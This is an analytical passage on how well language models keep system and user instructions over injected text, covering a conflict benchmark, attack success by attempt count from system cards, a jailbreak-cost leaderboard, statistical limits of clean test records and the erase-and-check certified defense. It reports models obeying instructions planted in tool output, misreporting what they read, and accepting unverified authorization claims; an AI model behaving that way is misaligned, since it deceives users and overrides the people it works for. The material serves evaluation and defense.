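McCauley and colleagues tested newer models on a wider range of conflicts. In 499 of the conflict scenarios in IH-Benchmark, a user's request conflicts with a system message. In the other 1,824, the user asks for something harmless, but the tool output contains an instruction the user never gave. Some of these scenarios run in simulated coding, shopping and health-support systems, where the model chooses its own tool calls and each call can change what later ones return. The researchers ran every scenario five times on 32 configurations of current models, 19 closed and 13 with downloadable weights.

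| Model | System message kept over user | User's task kept over tool text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Closed models did better on average, but Gemma, an open model with 31 billion parameters, beat most of them, while a Qwen model more than seven times its size followed nearly every planted instruction. Differences this large between models of similar design are hard to explain by any limit that applies to all of them, and suggest that training is the cause.

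To pass, a model usually only had to obey the higher-ranked rule, so refusing everything would have earned many points. The models weren't refusing everything, because in scenarios without a conflict they succeeded 96.6 percent of the time with system messages and 98.3 percent with tool output.

### Which rules give way

Results varied widely by kind of rule. With system messages, the models stayed within permitted topics and opinions 93.8 percent of the time, but obeyed a ban on all tool calls only 53.2 percent of the time. When the conflict came from tool output, they refused to close other customers' support tickets 94.0 percent of the time, but ignored instructions about how to write the answer, such as changing the language or adding a disclaimer, only 49.8 percent of the time on average.

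One explanation is that safety training focuses on harmful actions, and answering in French isn't harmful. If so, many models have learned to avoid certain actions more than to rank sources of instructions. This matters when an attack asks for something that looks innocent. Tool text that told the model to misreport what it had read succeeded more than half the time, and a user who relies on the summary may never notice.

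McCauley and colleagues compared three versions of 99 system rules. Compliance rose from 78.3 percent when the rule was stated plainly to 93.2 percent when added clauses told the model to ignore attempts to override it. A third version also dictated the exact refusal, and compliance fell to 85.0 percent, with DeepSeek V3.1 falling from 88.6 to 41.1 percent. This was largely because a model could now fail by refusing in its own words, so the drop doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often.

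A detailed warning about tool output in the system message raised Grok 4.20's score from 31.0 to 88.9 percent, but Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5 percent. *IHEval* had found little benefit from stating the priority ranking. This difference may arise because newer models make better use of such statements, or because a warning about a specific danger works better than a general rule.

### Attackers who can try again

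Developers publish their own attack tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. VentureBeat reported that the card for Opus 4.6 was unusual in showing how attack success grew with the number of attempts. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in the table below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). They are estimates from 1,810 injection attacks collected by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company.

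| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan attacks | 15 | 8.5% |

The setting affected failure rates more than any other factor. Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt in a narrow coding environment but usually failed when it operated a graphical interface. A failure rate for the model therefore means very little unless the setting and number of attempts are also given.

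The graphical-interface figures also show that attempts did not all have the same independent chance of success. If each had an independent 17.8 percent chance, eight attempts would give a 79 percent chance of at least one success. The actual rate was still slightly below that after 200 attempts. Some targets must have been much harder than others, or many attempts must have repeated ideas that had already failed.

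OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker and released it in September 2026. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.99 percent of user attempts to override higher-ranked instructions. Its resistance to instructions in third-party content was 99.79 percent, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor. These percentages are averages per query, and an attacker can send many queries. The Gray Swan figure of 8.5 percent is more useful for someone deploying an agent because it accounts for repeated attempts.

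OpenAI also ran a test in which agents could find a message board full of improper instructions. Sol followed them in 52 percent of runs. Astra read and interacted with the board in 27 percent of runs but never followed the instructions.

These comparisons probably make the newer model look somewhat better than it is. Gray Swan collected its attacks in contests in early 2026, months before Astra came out, so nobody had adapted them to Astra. OpenAI makes a similar point about its fixed set of jailbreaks, which attacker models had written to defeat earlier models. To reduce the problem, OpenAI took half of that set from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and it tested Astra separately against attackers that adjusted to Astra's replies over several turns.

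Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, calls it the company's most robust model to date on an external test of indirect injection, in which attackers place instructions in content such as web pages. However, the model was somewhat more ready than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it couldn't check.

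For coding agents, Digital Applied (2026) cites attack success rates of 0.41 percent for Fable 5 and 2.09 percent for Opus 4.8 against adaptive attackers, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41 percent is the chance per attempt and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the model is far more secure. The rate for Opus 4.8 is also higher than the zero for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in February. Opus 4.8 may have been weaker, but it seems more likely that the later test used a better attacker.

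The numbers date quickly. By November 11, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was already reviewing the card for Anthropic's next version.

### The price of a jailbreak

Success rates don't measure what an attack costs. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated that cost in July 2026 for requests about mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks. They assembled jailbreaks from 67 known building blocks, testing 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one of five domains.

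| Model | Universal among 1,000 random | Universal among 500 expert-guided | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | lower bound only |

Expertise raised the share of attempts that produced a universal jailbreak from 6.3 to 77 percent on Grok and from 1.8 to 46 percent on Gemini. An estimate based on random search can therefore overstate the effort a skilled attacker would need.

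Newer releases were not always more secure. Expert-guided testing found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had about as many as its predecessor, or more, in every other domain. The testing also found none in the models that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol replaced. Security differed more between companies than between consecutive versions from the same company.

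Timm and colleagues estimated that the cost varied more than a hundredfold across models. For the two models where they found no universal jailbreak, the cost is a statistical lower bound for someone who uses the same random search, and a different method might cost less. They left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which are often more powerful. In 2025, such attacks defeated most of the published defenses that had reported near-zero failure rates.

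The leaderboard also measures complete products, which may include filters outside the model, so a zero doesn't show that the model itself ranks instructions well. Even a single successful attack can be hard to establish. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher said he had broken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

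### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails a randomly chosen test with probability p. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. That falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. So if a tester sees no failures in n tests, failure rates above 3/n are implausible, because a model with such a rate would pass them all less than 5 percent of the time. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the average failure rate is 0.3 percent.

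The leaderboard's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. If a random sample of 1,000 was representative and contained no universal jailbreak, up to 0.3 percent of all combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. That would be 300,000, and an attacker needs only one.

Independence is also a demanding condition. Opus 4.6 passed all five runs of each of 1,824 tool-output scenarios. Treating these 9,120 passes as independent gives an upper limit of 0.03 percent on the failure rate. But repeated runs of one scenario provide little evidence about others, and counting each scenario once raises the limit to 0.16 percent. The scenarios also come from only 28 families, each built from shared templates. If scenarios in a family nearly always pass or fail together, there are effectively 28 trials, and the upper limit for a new family is about 10 percent.

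Even the 10 percent figure applies only to new attack families chosen in the same way as the old ones. The 17.8 percent failure rate on a graphical interface does not contradict the perfect score, because the attacks there came from a different source.

No number of trials without a violation can bound the worst-case violation rate. A model that reveals its PIN only after one particular 20-token string would almost certainly pass a billion random tests. The 3/n rule would then correctly put its average failure rate below three in a billion, but the model would still fail every time it received that string.

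In OpenAI's card, "worst-case defender success rate" means how often the model resists all n of an attacker's attempts. This measures budgeted robustness, which is useful but doesn't cover every prompt. Elsewhere in the card, after reporting that Astra made no attempt to exploit two planted security weaknesses, OpenAI cautions that a zero rate there does not establish good behavior in every real setting.

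### Proving a bound for every prompt in a class

A certified defense comes with a proof that covers all attacks of some kind, including ones nobody has tried. Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a simple example. It relies on a filter that recognizes harmful requests. In its simplest form, it protects against text added to the end of a request:

1. Check the whole prompt with the filter.
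2. Erase the last token and check what remains, then erase another, and continue until d tokens are gone.
3. Block the prompt if the filter objects to any of these versions.

Suppose erase-and-check removes up to d = 20 tokens from the end of a prompt, and an attacker adds 20 tokens to a harmful request that the filter would recognize by itself. The last of the 21 checks runs on the original request alone, so the defense blocks the prompt whatever the 20 tokens are. If the filter recognizes 95 percent of plain harmful requests, erase-and-check blocks at least 95 percent of them whatever ending of up to 20 tokens is added. Testing could not establish this guarantee, because the gpt-oss vocabulary allows about 10¹⁰⁶ such endings.

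Yet the class is tiny compared with what an attacker can write. For one 20-token request, those endings account for about one in 10¹⁰⁶ of all 40-token prompts. The guarantee doesn't cover an ending of 21 tokens or any rewording that the filter fails to recognize. Angell and colleagues' results with Phi-4 show how effective rewording can be.

The number of checks grows quickly as the defense covers larger classes of attack. To cover one block of up to 20 tokens inserted anywhere in a 1,000-token prompt, the defense has to run about 20,000 checks. If the attacker can scatter 20 tokens through the prompt, the defense has to run more than 10⁴¹. More checks also mean more false alarms. If a filter wrongly flagged 1 percent of texts and its errors were independent, running 21 checks would block 19 percent of harmless prompts. The errors aren't independent, because the checked versions of a prompt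 are so similar, but adding checks can't lower the false alarm rate.

The certificate fits instruction priority poorly because it assumes that an attacker starts from a request the filter already recognizes and adds a little text. An attacker who controls a web page can write every word of it, and the filter would have to judge whether the page's instructions conflict with what the user wanted. The number 95 in the example also comes from testing the filter on ordinary requests. The proof extends that measured average to many endings, but the average still has to be measured.

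### Rates, costs and certain failure

Training may keep lowering the failure rate without bringing it to zero, as the formula for RLHF's best possible model predicts. Astra's 99.99 percent and the improvement from 27.0 to 8.5 percent are consistent with this prediction, but they are weak support for the formula because they are also consistent with any other theory that allows improvement.

The mixture theorem predicts that attacks become harder when training lowers the starting weight of the ill-behaved component. Attacks would also be harder if only a few rare strings triggered a violation. The hundredfold spread in prices shows that developers can make attacks much more expensive, but prices alone can't show which of these mechanisms is responsible.

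The mixture theorem goes further and predicts nearly certain failure once the prompt is long enough. None of the attack tests in this section measured how success changes with prompt length, so they don't test that prediction. They mostly varied the number of attempts, and with unlimited attempts, an attack with any fixed chance of success above zero will eventually succeed.

For a realistic attacker, how quickly the success rate rises with repeated attempts matters more than its eventual limit, and a measurement at one number of attempts can't show this. If every attempt in every Gray Swan scenario had the same independent chance of success, Astra's 8.5 percent within 15 attempts would mean about 0.6 percent per attempt, and 69 percent within 200 attempts. If attacks always succeeded in 8.5 percent of the scenarios and never in the rest, the rate would still be 8.5 percent after 200 attempts.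 The results for Opus 4.6 lie between these extremes. Its success rate kept growing well beyond the first attempt, though much more slowly than equal, independent chances would predict. About a fifth of the attacks had still not succeeded after 200 attempts, and these results don't show whether they would succeed with more attempts, such as 2,000, or never.

On balance, the data best fit the view that successful attacks are taking more effort, at least against models from the companies that have invested most in defense. They do not show that such attacks are beyond attackers' reach. If every attempt against a given model had the same chance of success, the improvement from Sol to Astra would raise the expected number of attempts from about 48 to about 170. Automated attackers pay for computing time, so if the price of an attempt fell to a quarter over the same period, breaking Astra would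 cost slightly less than breaking Sol had.
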